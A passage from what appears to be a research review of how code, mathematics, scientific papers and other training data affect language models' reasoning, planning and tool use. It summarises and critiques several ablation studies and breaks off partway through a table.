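The model with code did better on all four tests, and on three of them it beat a text-only model five times its size. But the logic scores are all consistent with a test of 22 questions, which would make the gain there one more correct answer. Code was also added to the training text instead of replacing some of it, so the code model trained on more data. By Petty and colleagues' count, it trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion. The tokenizers and some training settings differed as well, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from code. Adding code during fine-tuning instead of pretraining helped on two of the four tests and hurt on the other two.

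Aryabumi and colleagues controlled the amount of training better. They trained 64 models, most with 470 million parameters and some with 2.8 billion, and tested them on up to 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language and on questions about world knowledge. In their best-known result, adding code improved language reasoning by up to 8.2% in relative terms, so a model that scored 50 without code would score up to about 54 with it.

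The 8.2% comes from a model that trained first on half code and half text, and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. A model that kept the half-and-half mixture throughout gained only 3.2% over the text-only model. Much of the headline gain therefore seems to depend on the order of training, with most of the text coming last. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a single mixture, they got these changes relative to a model without code:

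| Share of code | Language reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Roughly the same as at 25% | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

At 25% code, the model scored slightly higher on reasoning and slightly lower on knowledge. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code, from zero for the model trained on no code.

Petty and colleagues found a sharper split between tasks, using the fixed-budget and additive designs described in the section on retraining. They fine-tuned each model to translate sentences into a logical notation, in which "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes an eating event with the hedgehog as agent and the cake as its object. The test sentences used familiar words and phrases in new positions. On the harder sentences in a simplified version of the notation, the trend line rose about 15 points between no code and all code. Arithmetic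 also improved, especially with longer numbers.

More code made the models worse at tasks with ordinary English output, including turning active sentences into passive ones, answering general-knowledge questions, and judging what people mean. In one test question, a speaker asks, "But aren't you afraid?", another replies that sharks never attack anybody, and the model has to say whether the reply means yes or no. Accuracy on such questions fell even in the additive design, where every model was trained on the same amount of English.

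Petty and colleagues also looked at all the non-programming multiple-choice tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. Under a fixed budget, more code widened the spread of effects across tasks and raised the top quarter of them, but its average effect was not statistically significant. This does not fit well with the idea that code teaches a general reasoning skill, although models with 374 million parameters may be too small to show one.

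### An ablation of pure code

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the claim with a stricter definition of code. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains: web pages, code, text that mixes code and prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

"Code" in this corpus means standalone programs, mostly from GitHub. Zhao and colleagues removed comments and explanations, and kept files in which more than 60% of what remained was code. They assigned notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown files and code embedded in written explanations to the mixed domain.

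They then trained one model on everything and another without the pure code, scaling up the remaining domains in proportion to keep the budget fixed. Both training sets included the mixed domain. The models were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts".

As expected, the model without pure code did worse on programming. But it did better at mathematics. The table shows how including pure code changed the scores, relative to leaving it out:

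| Mathematics test | Change with pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% |
| All mathematics tests | −14.38% |

Scores on two common-sense tests, PIQA and HellaSwag, were also a little over 2% lower with code. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pure code improves programming but does not improve reasoning in general, and that it competes with mathematics for the training budget.

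The percentages make some of the losses look larger than they are. Models get few of the hardest problems right, so a drop of a few points can halve the score. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four smaller models: two mixture-of-experts models, and two ordinary ones with 1 and 5 billion parameters. Averaging the individual mathematics scores they list for each model gives a loss of 0.9 to 2.1 points from including code, or about 3 to 6% in relative terms. (The paper's own averages, which may cover further tests, give 1.3 to 5.0 points.)

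Whether code helped or hurt also varied between tests. On a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, code lowered the scores of all four smaller models by 3 to 7 points. On OlympiadBench, where the main model had lost almost half its score, code raised all four scores by 1 to 4 points. At every size tried, pure code brought no overall gain in mathematics under a fixed budget. The 14.38% figure and the very large losses on the hardest tests are much less certain than that result.

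### What counts as code

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they call code and what the model without code had instead.

| Study | What counted as code | What the model without code had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | Nothing |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | GitHub code, with web markup in some mixtures | Text from which they had removed GitHub and StackExchange |
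| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files, including comments | English web pages (in the fixed-budget design) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programs without comments or explanations | More of all other domains, including mathematics and mixed code and prose |

Aryabumi and colleagues trained their text-only model without any GitHub or StackExchange data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, however, the model trained without pure code had more notebooks and programming discussions in its training data than the model trained with it, and these contain a good deal of code. Their 5-billion-parameter model still solved 25% of HumanEval's Python problems when trained without pure code, compared with 49% when trained with it.

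The earlier studies tested whether a model with hardly any code in its training data benefits from getting some. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model that already has plenty of code mixed with explanations also benefits from bare programs. Some benefit in the first case is consistent with no benefit in the second.

Aryabumi and colleagues found some evidence that the prose around code improves language reasoning, but also that the code itself matters. Starting from a model trained only on web-based code, they replaced 15% of the code with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks. Language reasoning rose by 6.3% and programming fell by 9.4%. Replacing 20% with markup such as HTML and Markdown raised reasoning by 2.8%. But a model trained only on code would probably improve with almost any extra English. The most effective replacement was 10% of better code, made up of synthetic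 Python problems with formally verified solutions, which raised reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains in earlier work to mixed text that includes explicit reasoning. Their ablation can't confirm this because they never removed the mixed domain on its own. Their other evidence comes from an experiment with structured mathematics, which the next section covers.

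Some evidence suggests that more broadly defined code also helps with mathematics. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models at Meta, leaving out one dataset at a time. Removing StarCoder, a collection of code, raised the loss on mathematical text as well as on code. StarCoder helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages, helped code. However, this experiment measured loss. The mathematical text also included samples from Algebraic Stack, which is largely mathematical code, so a model could predict that part better simply because it knew more programming.

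### How much the extra mathematics explains

The replacement problem also complicates this result. When Zhao and colleagues removed the pure code, they also trained the model on more mathematics, as they acknowledge in an appendix. Some of the improvement in mathematics must come from that extra data, and a rough calculation suggests that all of it could.

Typical corpora are 10 to 30% code, so suppose that the share was 20%. Scaling up the rest would then give the comparison model 25% more mathematical text. Removing all the mathematics, in a separate ablation, cost the four smaller models 13 to 16 points on average. If every token of mathematics were worth the same, 25% more would add between 3 and 4 points:

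0.25 × 13 ≈ 3.3 and 0.25 × 16 = 4.

The gap is only 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the extra mathematics would explain it even if each additional token raised the score only a quarter to a half as much as the average token. A smaller benefit of that size is plausible given diminishing returns.

The extra mathematics was probably new text rather than repeats, which would make it more valuable. Training ran for 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. Covering all 10 trillion tokens would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens, so the models most likely saw only a sample of the corpus.

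The reason for the gap matters a great deal for the claim about reasoning, though hardly at all for a developer with a fixed budget, since tokens used for code are not available for mathematics. The ablation shows only that pure code does less for mathematics than a blend that includes mathematics. Code could still help reasoning, harm it, or have no effect. An experiment that replaced the code with web pages alone, and kept the amounts of mathematics and mixed text constant, would distinguish these possibilities.

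### Fine-tuning on damaged code

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which features of code, if any, help models reason. They damaged code in controlled ways and fine-tuned models on the results, running 3,331 experiments on models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

One group of researchers started with 120,000 programming instructions with solutions in ten languages, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and an equal number of ordinary instructions without code. They compared fine-tuning on the code, on the ordinary instructions, and on an equal mix of the two with no fine-tuning. Either the code or the mix gave the best result on 64% of the language tasks and on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding.

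Waheed and colleagues made some changes to the code's form, for example by deleting all spaces and line breaks or rewriting the program in an invented language. They made other changes to its meaning by renaming variables to var_0 and var_1, swapping keywords for nonsense words, shuffling comments between programs, or writing absurd comments that contradicted the code.

Nearly all the changes lowered scores. Changes to form did more damage than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and programming, but the models still performed surprisingly well with misleading comments. This suggests that they learned more from the regular layout of code than from the meaning of its names and comments.

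The category of form includes rewriting the program as pseudocode (an informal outline) or as a flowchart. Outside code generation, these versions often worked as well as real code or better. Rewriting the same solution as numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst. A model thus seems to benefit from compact notation that shows loops and branches, but it doesn't seem to need runnable code.

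The robustness to bad comments can be reconciled with Zhao and colleagues' emphasis on mixed text, because each of Waheed and colleagues' examples pairs an English instruction with a program that carries it out. Even with every comment deleted, the example still connects prose and code, so it resembles the mixed domain more than the pure one.

The choice of programming language made little difference overall. Python tended to be best for language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

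All of these models had already been pretrained, and some post-trained, so they had presumably been trained on a lot of intact code. Fine-tuning on damaged code may only affect how readily they use what they learned from the intact code. A model trained only on damaged code from the start might do much worse.

### Three possible mechanisms

One proposed mechanism is that code teaches models to track changing state. To predict what a program prints, a model has to keep track of each variable's value as it changes. An agent has a similar problem when it has to remember what is in a shopping cart after several items have been added and removed.

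Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested whether training on code helps models track entities in ordinary language. They compared existing models with versions that had trained further on code. Each model reads a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 changes, such as moving the map from Box 6 to Box 2, and then has to say what each box contains.

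The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and a 7B DeepSeek model did consistently better than the non-code versions when the contents of a box had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 8B. Once a box had changed its contents more than a couple of times, neither version of these two models beat a baseline that guessed from the objects already mentioned with that box. Code may therefore help only models that are already large enough.

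The code versions were also trained on more tokens overall, by 500 billion for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. Further training on mathematics partly tests whether any additional structured text would have the same effect. It brought no consistent benefit, and raised one 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.5% to 47.9% on boxes whose contents had changed. But the mathematical datasets were smaller, and several of those models had already been trained on code. The evidence that code improves state tracking is suggestive, and a retraining experiment with equal budgets could settle whether it does.

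The effect of training on code is clearer on coding tasks. CruxEval tests whether a model can work out what a short Python function returns, or which input would produce a given output. Zhao and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% on it with pure code in its training data and 28.1% without.

Nested structure is another candidate. Programs have loops inside functions and brackets inside brackets, so a model has to track what is still open. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) isolated this feature by training tiny models on meaningless strings of matching brackets. After fine-tuning, these models were much better at finding an item in a long sequence than models that started from random parameters. The advantage disappeared when the brackets matched but didn't have to nest, as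 in "([)]".

Other artificial data helped with other skills. Training models to remove repeated symbols from sequences helped with sorting, for example, and training them on a simple rule for updating rows of zeros and ones helped with addition. So models can learn something useful from structured data that has no meaning. But most of these models had two layers and a hidden size of 16, and each was trained on a single rule. It is still unclear whether the effect matters in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

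In a small check, Petty and colleagues tested whether code helped merely by teaching their models to close the brackets in logical formulas. More code hardly changed how often the brackets balanced. The models did get better at assigning roles, such as who ate what, so the benefit went beyond matching brackets.

The last candidate is that programs are procedures with every step written out. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that code for calculating a slope strongly influenced a model's answers to questions about slopes. But Waheed and colleagues found that plain-English steps, which describe the procedure just as explicitly, helped least. Perhaps the notation and the procedure are both needed. It is also possible that a procedure mostly helps with problems it can solve, in which case code would teach many separate methods rather than a general habit of careful reasoning.

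### Planning and tool use

Most of the evidence so far comes from exams, arithmetic and short puzzles. Claims that code improves planning or tool use often rest on these results and on the assumption that whatever helps with a logic question also helps an agent finish a task. Few experiments test this assumption directly.

The clearest result on planning comes from *Plansformer* (2022), which fine-tuned two language models on the same Blocksworld puzzles with the same settings. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. T5, trained on natural language, produced valid plans 32% of the time, while CodeT5, a similar model trained on code, did so 90% of the time.

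The difference is very large, but it may reflect notation more than planning. The puzzles and plans use a formal language that looks like code, and CodeT5 has a tokenizer designed for code. A fairer test would also describe the blocks and moves in plain English. The models are also small and old, and they learned the puzzle from examples rather than working it out.

*Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Langauge Models by Scaling Code-form Planning* (2024) introduces a method for training a model to write a plan as code before it answers. The method raised scores by a relative average of 25.1% on tasks that included mathematics, questions requiring several facts, and decision-making. This is evidence that code is a useful format for plans, but the comparison didn't vary the amount of code in pretraining, so it doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary programs makes a model plan better.

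*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct test for agents that write software. The report explains how Cursor trained a model for the agent in its programming tool. In a side experiment, Cursor trained three versions of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen model further on mostly code, using a small, a medium and a large amount of computing. Each version then went through the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The lower a version's loss on Cursor's own code, the more reward it earned as an agent.

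This experiment links code in training to an agent's success over many steps, and a difference remained after the agent's reinforcement learning. But the agent's job was programming, so the result could reflect better programming rather than better planning or use of tools. The experiment compared only three versions of the model, all built on one that already specialised in code, and none got the same amount of additional training on other text.

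Evidence on tool use outside programming is thinner still. *Lemur* (2023) describes an attempt to build a general agent by training Llama 2 70B on 90 billion more tokens, with ten parts code to one part text, and then on 300,000 instruction examples. Comparing the resulting model with the original Llama 2 would therefore mix the effect of code with the effects of longer training and instruction tuning.

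*Hephaestus* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) recommends roughly equal parts of code, ordinary text and data about agents for training a model to use tools. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on different shares of agent data and found that about 36% worked best. They kept the ratio of code to text fixed throughout, so the experiment supports using about a third agent data, but the even split between code and text is an assumption. They included code to strengthen reasoning and didn't measure its effect on tool use.

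None of these experiments tested how code affects a model's ability to bargain, mislead someone or notice that it is being tested. The closest result is from Petty and colleagues, who found that more code made models worse at working out the answer a speaker implied.

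## What mathematics and scientific text contribute

Mathematics is the other domain that developers often credit with teaching models to reason, because a worked solution shows each step. In most studies of this idea, though, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on mathematical problems and test it on something else. If the model gets better at planning, the fine-tuning may have taught it something new, or it may only have brought out skills the model already had from pretraining. To find out what mathematical text contributes to pretraining, researchers have to change the pretraining text.

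### Removing mathematics from pretraining

Zhao and colleagues, who compared models trained with and without pure code, ran the same experiment for mathematics. They took out the mathematics domain, which consists of formal expressions, proofs, derivations and problems with solutions, and scaled up everything else to keep the budget fixed. The table shows how including mathematics changed the main model's scores, relative to leaving it out:

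| Test | Change with mathematics |
|---|---|
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | +37.11% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +11.26% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −2.94% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | −6.12% |
| CruxEval (working out what a function returns) | −17.30% |

On these figures, mathematics helps a model devise an algorithm but makes it worse at tracing what a given program does. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in their four smaller models, but most of the scores in their appendix don't show it. All four did better on CruxEval with mathematics, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. On Codeforces, one model rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, two stayed at 1.17%, and one fell from 5.85% to 1.17%. Eight of the twelve small models in the appendix, including those trained without code, scored exactly 1.17%, so that is probably what a model scores when it can hardly do the test. With scores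 this low, a gain of a point or two can look like a 40% improvement. Only the small loss on HellaSwag appears in all four models.

In the appendix, the models trained with mathematics averaged 0.2 to 2.8 points higher across the ten programming tests, although the models without it had trained on more code. Mathematics therefore seems to help programming at least as much as the blend of text that replaced it, but pure code did not similarly help mathematics.

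Removing the mathematics domain lowered scores proportionally more on harder problems. The 5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.6% to 44.3% on school word problems, from 38.0% to 11.6% on the competition problems in MATH, and from 15.6% to 2.7% on OlympiadBench. Web pages, notebooks and books presumably contain enough arithmetic to teach a model to solve the easier problems. A developer who wanted a model without mathematical skill would have to remove that text as well.

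### Mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues hypothesized that explicit, orderly reasoning matters more than code itself. To test this, they searched their mathematics corpus for texts that show intermediate steps such as subgoals, separate cases and checks. They call these texts "cognitive scaffolds".

Their example problem is to find every integer n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution, organized under numbered headings, defines d as n² + n + 1 and shows that n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by d. It uses this to reduce the condition to "d divides 2n + 1", then limits the possible values of n.

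To find these texts, the researchers trained FastText, a small and fast text classifier, on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web prose. They ran it on the mathematics corpus and kept the texts that scored above a threshold for resembling code. A check of a sample found no actual code. The selected texts averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in the original mathematics, were about five times as long, and had far more indentation.

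On validation data, 99.98% of the samples that the classifier labelled as structured were structured, and it found 96.65% of all structured samples. But the structured samples in its training data were all pieces of code, so these figures show that it can tell code from prose but are little evidence of whether it can recognise good mathematical reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with scaffolds and kept mathematics at the same share of the corpus:

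| Test | Change with scaffolds |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.78% |
| CollegeMath | +30.05% |
| MATH | +23.17% |
| MathBench | +14.51% |
| CMath | −2.00% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | −6.29% |
| All mathematics tests | +17.56% |

Programming scores fell by only about 1%. Because the scaffolds replaced other mathematics, these gains can't be due to more mathematics, as the gains in the code ablation might be. They might be due to the scaffolds' length, since long, detailed solutions could help with hard problems regardless of layout. A comparison with equally long solutions in ordinary paragraphs would test this. The researchers tried only one level of replacement and don't claim that more would be better.

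The experiment only indirectly supports their account of reasoning in general, because all the gains they report are in mathematics. They suggest that scaffolds might also help with designing experiments or verifying programs, but didn't test either.

### Further pretraining on mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, looked for effects outside mathematics. They took two models that other developers had trained further on mathematical text, and compared each with the model it started from. DeepSeekMath started from DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, and Rho-Math from Mistral-7B, a general one. All four went through the same fine-tuning on general conversation before the tests. The table shows how many points the mathematical text added or removed:

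| Test | DeepSeekMath | Rho-Math |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from rules) | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | +6.8 | +0.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −1.0 | −4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +6.0 | −4.1 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | +3.8 | +1.7 |
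| Average | +2.1 | −1.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that further pretraining on mathematics generalises to some extent, and they emphasise DeepSeekMath's gains on six of the eight tests. Rho-Math gained on four and lost on four, and its average fell. The difference may be due to the models they started from. DeepSeekMath started from a programming model, which has a lot to gain from almost any text about the world, whereas Rho-Math started from Mistral-7B, which was already a general model. DeepSeekMath also had more training than the model it is compared with, so some of its gain could come simply from that.

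### Fine-tuning on solutions

The same study also found that in post-training, the length of the solutions mattered more than their subject. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a mixture of conversation and mathematical problems with short solutions, it scored lower on six of the eight general tests than when they fine-tuned it on conversation alone. This happened whether the solutions were in words or included code.

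Long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on just 817 mathematical problems, with solutions that include checking and correcting earlier steps. It beat the original model on all six non-mathematical tests that Zhou and colleagues gave it. Its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on logic puzzles and from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA. Its answers also became much longer, with the average LogiQA answer growing from about 410 tokens to 2,300.

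The researchers then took the training data of a similar model, s1.1, and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions. A model fine-tuned on the shortened solutions did worse than the original Qwen model on nearly every test, even though the problems were the same. LIMO's 817 problems probably taught it to spend longer on each question, using abilities it already had from pretraining, rather than teaching it much about logic.

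### Measuring transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, included a test of planning. They evaluated more than 20 public reasoning models and summarised each with a "transferability index". For each test, they calculated the relative gain over the base model,

gain = (new score − base score) / base score,

and then averaged the gains within each group of tests. The index is

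100 × (average gain on other tests) / (average gain on mathematics tests).

An index of 50 means that the other scores rose half as much, in relative terms, as the mathematics scores. A negative index means that the other scores fell while the mathematics scores improved.

Models trained with reinforcement learning generally had a higher index than models fine-tuned on written solutions. Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on a set of 47,000 mathematical problems. The first learned to imitate a larger model's long reasoning, the second learned from the larger model's answers without long reasoning, and the third went through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

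| Test (scores in %) | Base model | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
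| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (telling facts from inventions) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Fine-tuning improved mathematics and science but lowered programming, healthcare, instruction following and HaluEval.

The planning scores rose sharply under all three methods, and the two fine-tuned models scored slightly higher than the third. ACPBench asks multiple-choice questions about actions, their effects and plans in 13 classical planning problems. The base model scored 10.7%, which is below chance unless each question had more than nine options. It was probably failing to answer in the right form, so much of the rise may reflect learning to pick an option. Even a real improvement in answering questions about plans would be weak evidence that a model can carry one out. The fine-tuned models'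 near-zero HaluEval scores may also reflect answers in the wrong form, which would be a less serious loss than forgetting how to tell facts from inventions.

The low base score also distorts the index. For the model fine-tuned without long reasoning, the average gain in mathematics was only 0.180. Its gains on the other reasoning tests were 0.14 in science, −0.21 in programming, −0.07 in healthcare and 5.48 in planning, which average 1.336. The index is therefore

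100 × 1.336 / 0.180 ≈ 742.

Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, which did better on three of those four tests. Without ACPBench, the index is about −25 for the fine-tuned model and about +15 for the reinforcement learning model. The two methods still differ, but most of the apparent transfer to other kinds of reasoning came from this planning test.

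Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how far each method moves the model from its starting point, which they measured by comparing the new models' choice of tokens with the base model's. In one test, the user asks for an email telling his boss that he is quitting. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the model's response, while fine-tuning changed 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation. A follow-up later that year, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), found that reinforcement learning on mathematics again disturbed other skills less than fine-tuning did, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

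These results are more consistent with Zhou and colleagues' than they first seem. Both groups tested LIMO, and Huan and colleagues also found positive transfer to other reasoning tests, with an index of 16.8. LIMO's index was −6.7 on tests that need little reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues didn't use.

### Mathematics or code in post-training

If mathematics and code both help with reasoning, a developer may want to know which one transfers better. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi compared them while developing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, describe how they first fine-tuned the model on long solutions in several subjects, and then tried reinforcement learning on different kinds of problem:

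| Reinforcement learning on | LiveCodeBench (code) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned model) | 64.6 | 79.6 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics only | 68.6 | 83.1 | 61.3 |
| Code only | 70.8 | 79.2 | 59.7 |
| Science only | 63.7 | 77.7 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics, then code | 69.6 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 67.1 | 79.7 | 61.4 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 4.0 points, almost two thirds of the gain from code alone, while training on code alone did not improve mathematics. Chaabane and colleagues saw the same asymmetry during fine-tuning, where a mostly mathematical mixture beat both more balanced mixtures and those centred on code. They conclude that mathematical reasoning transfers to other domains more than other domains transfer to mathematics.

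Some of these differences are small. AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.9-point gap between mathematics and code amounts to about one problem, although the researchers averaged many attempts. They also report the best score that each run reached, which inflates every run's result. The science result may reflect how answers were scored more than the subject itself, because a language model judged the science answers, whereas software could check the mathematics and run the code.

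The team used mathematics alone for the final model. Adding a stage of code had lowered the average score on a wider set of tests, which included τ²-bench's telecom tasks and Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. This is weak evidence that mathematics is at least as good as code for training an agent, but the average also covers mathematics and general knowledge, so the agent tasks may have contributed little to the drop.

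Other post-training experiments suggest that the subject of the problems matters less than it seems to. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any one of four domains raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH problems by about 20 points. The mathematical skill must have come largely from pretraining if other kinds of problem could bring it out. Logic and puzzle scores, however, hardly changed without training on logic and puzzles. In the distillation experiments in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small model learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers. Questions about code or science improved the small model's mathematics nearly as much as mathematical questions did, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

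Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always transfer like this. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models fine-tuned on either mathematics or code failed at the other. Some of those models had no language pretraining, so they had few other skills for fine-tuning to bring out.

High mathematics scores are also a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) compares finished models on ordinary mathematics tests and on the separate abilities that an agent needs to work on mathematics. GLM-4.7 did very well on the ordinary tests but poorly on the agentic abilities, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar mathematics scores but quite different agentic ones. The paper suggests that specialised mathematical training may weaken agentic skill. Comparing finished models can't establish that, because they differ in much more than their mathematical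 training.

### Scientific web pages

Scientific text makes up a large share of some pretraining corpora, but researchers have studied its effects much less than those of mathematics. In the largest experiment, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex used a broad classifier to collect several trillion tokens of web pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Adding these pages to pretraining raised scores on engineering tests but lowered scores elsewhere. Yandex suspected that the classifier had let in too much irrelevant material.

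The team then filtered the pages for expert knowledge and selected physics documents, which cut the collection to several hundred billion tokens. It also had a language model rewrite documents in the 19 formats it had used for mathematical pages, such as lecture notes, university-level problems with answers, and conversations between two students. In small training runs, the new data improved STEM and engineering scores, and it also improved mathematics scores after the models were fine-tuned. Yandex published no figures for this experiment, and because the team applied the filtering and rewriting together, it is unclear which solved the problem.

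Yandex's results in other domains suggest that the rewriting matters. For mathematics, the team rewrote about 10% of its selected web pages, producing 115 billion tokens. After identical fine-tuning, models pretrained with this data scored 3 to 10 points higher on every mathematics test. For medicine, models trained on rewritten articles did substantially better than those trained on the originals. The contribution of scientific text therefore depends a good deal on its form, and a developer who measured only the original articles would underestimate it.

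### Papers and textbooks

A published paper presents a finished argument and leaves out most of the decisions that led to it. ByteDance tested whether putting those decisions back makes papers more useful for training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, processed 1.8 million papers in this way:

1. A language model summarises each section of the paper.
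2. From the summaries, it writes a request that the paper might have answered, and a plan for the whole paper.
3. Before each section, it adds a passage of deliberation about what the section should establish.
4. After the last section, it adds a review of the findings, followed by the paper's own abstract.

The sections and the abstract keep their original wording. The result is about twice as long as the source, with a median of 28,000 to 29,000 tokens per document, compared with 11,000 for the papers.

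Xu and colleagues further pretrained one model on these documents and another on the same papers as plain text, then fine-tuned both identically. The added plans and deliberation improved academic writing and the reading of long documents, while general reasoning held steady. The comparison is a careful test of the added text, but it can't measure what the papers contribute because both models trained on them.

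The plans are of limited use for teaching planning. The language model that wrote them had already seen summaries of the finished paper, so every plan succeeds. A real author drops a section when an experiment fails, and an agent has to make similar changes when a tool returns an error, but this procedure would not show a model how to make them.

*Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps. It prompts a language model to rewrite scientific text, working through the missing steps and explaining the strategy behind them wherever the original has "clearly" or "trivially".

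Most of the work on textbooks concerns post-training. *MegaScience* (2025) extracted 651,000 reasoning questions from 12,800 university textbooks. Base models fine-tuned on the project's data did better on scientific tasks than the developers' own fine-tuned versions. Zhou and colleagues also tested MAmmoTH2, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 10 million questions drawn from mathematical, scientific and engineering texts. It improved on four of their eight general tests and got worse on three, and its average hardly changed. Textbook questions can evidently improve answers about science, but these results show little sign of a wider effect on reasoning.

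### Planning and situational awareness

No published ablation seems to measure what scientific text contributes to planning, tool use or situational awareness. Yandex runs DeepPlanning and τ²-bench on some of its models but reports neither for the STEM pages. *SciAgentGym* (2026) is closest in subject because it tests agents that use scientific tools over several steps. But its training data consists of records of tool use, so it can't show whether training on papers makes a model a better agent.

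The missing experiment on planning would be fairly simple. A researcher could train one model on a corpus that includes academic papers and another on the same corpus with those papers replaced by ordinary web pages, give both the same agent fine-tuning, and compare them on a planning test. An experiment on situational awareness would need another step, because some scientific papers are about language models and how researchers test them. If removing all the papers lowered a model's score, the researcher would also have to train a model with only the AI papers removed to see whether scientific writing in general had made any difference.

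## What fiction, dialogue and psychology text contribute

Novels, advice columns and forum threads are full of people who want things, misunderstand each other and change their minds. A model seems much more likely to learn what others believe, and how to plan around it, from these texts than from code or mathematics. There is little evidence on this, however. One large study traces a social skill to particular kinds of web text, and a few fine-tuning experiments test theory of mind, but hardly any research connects such text to negotiation or strategy.

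### A map with 576 squares

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (first titled *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*), looked for the sources of social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They removed duplicates from Dolma 3, leaving about 1.26 billion documents, and used Wettig and colleagues' classifiers to sort the web pages and PDFs into 576 bins. Each bin combines one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as "social life, Q&A forum" or "health, academic writing".

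They sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens. TrackStar, the gradient method for tracing answers to documents, then scored each document's influence on four benchmarks. The benchmarks form a two-by-two design:

| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Social IQA (10,000 questions) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
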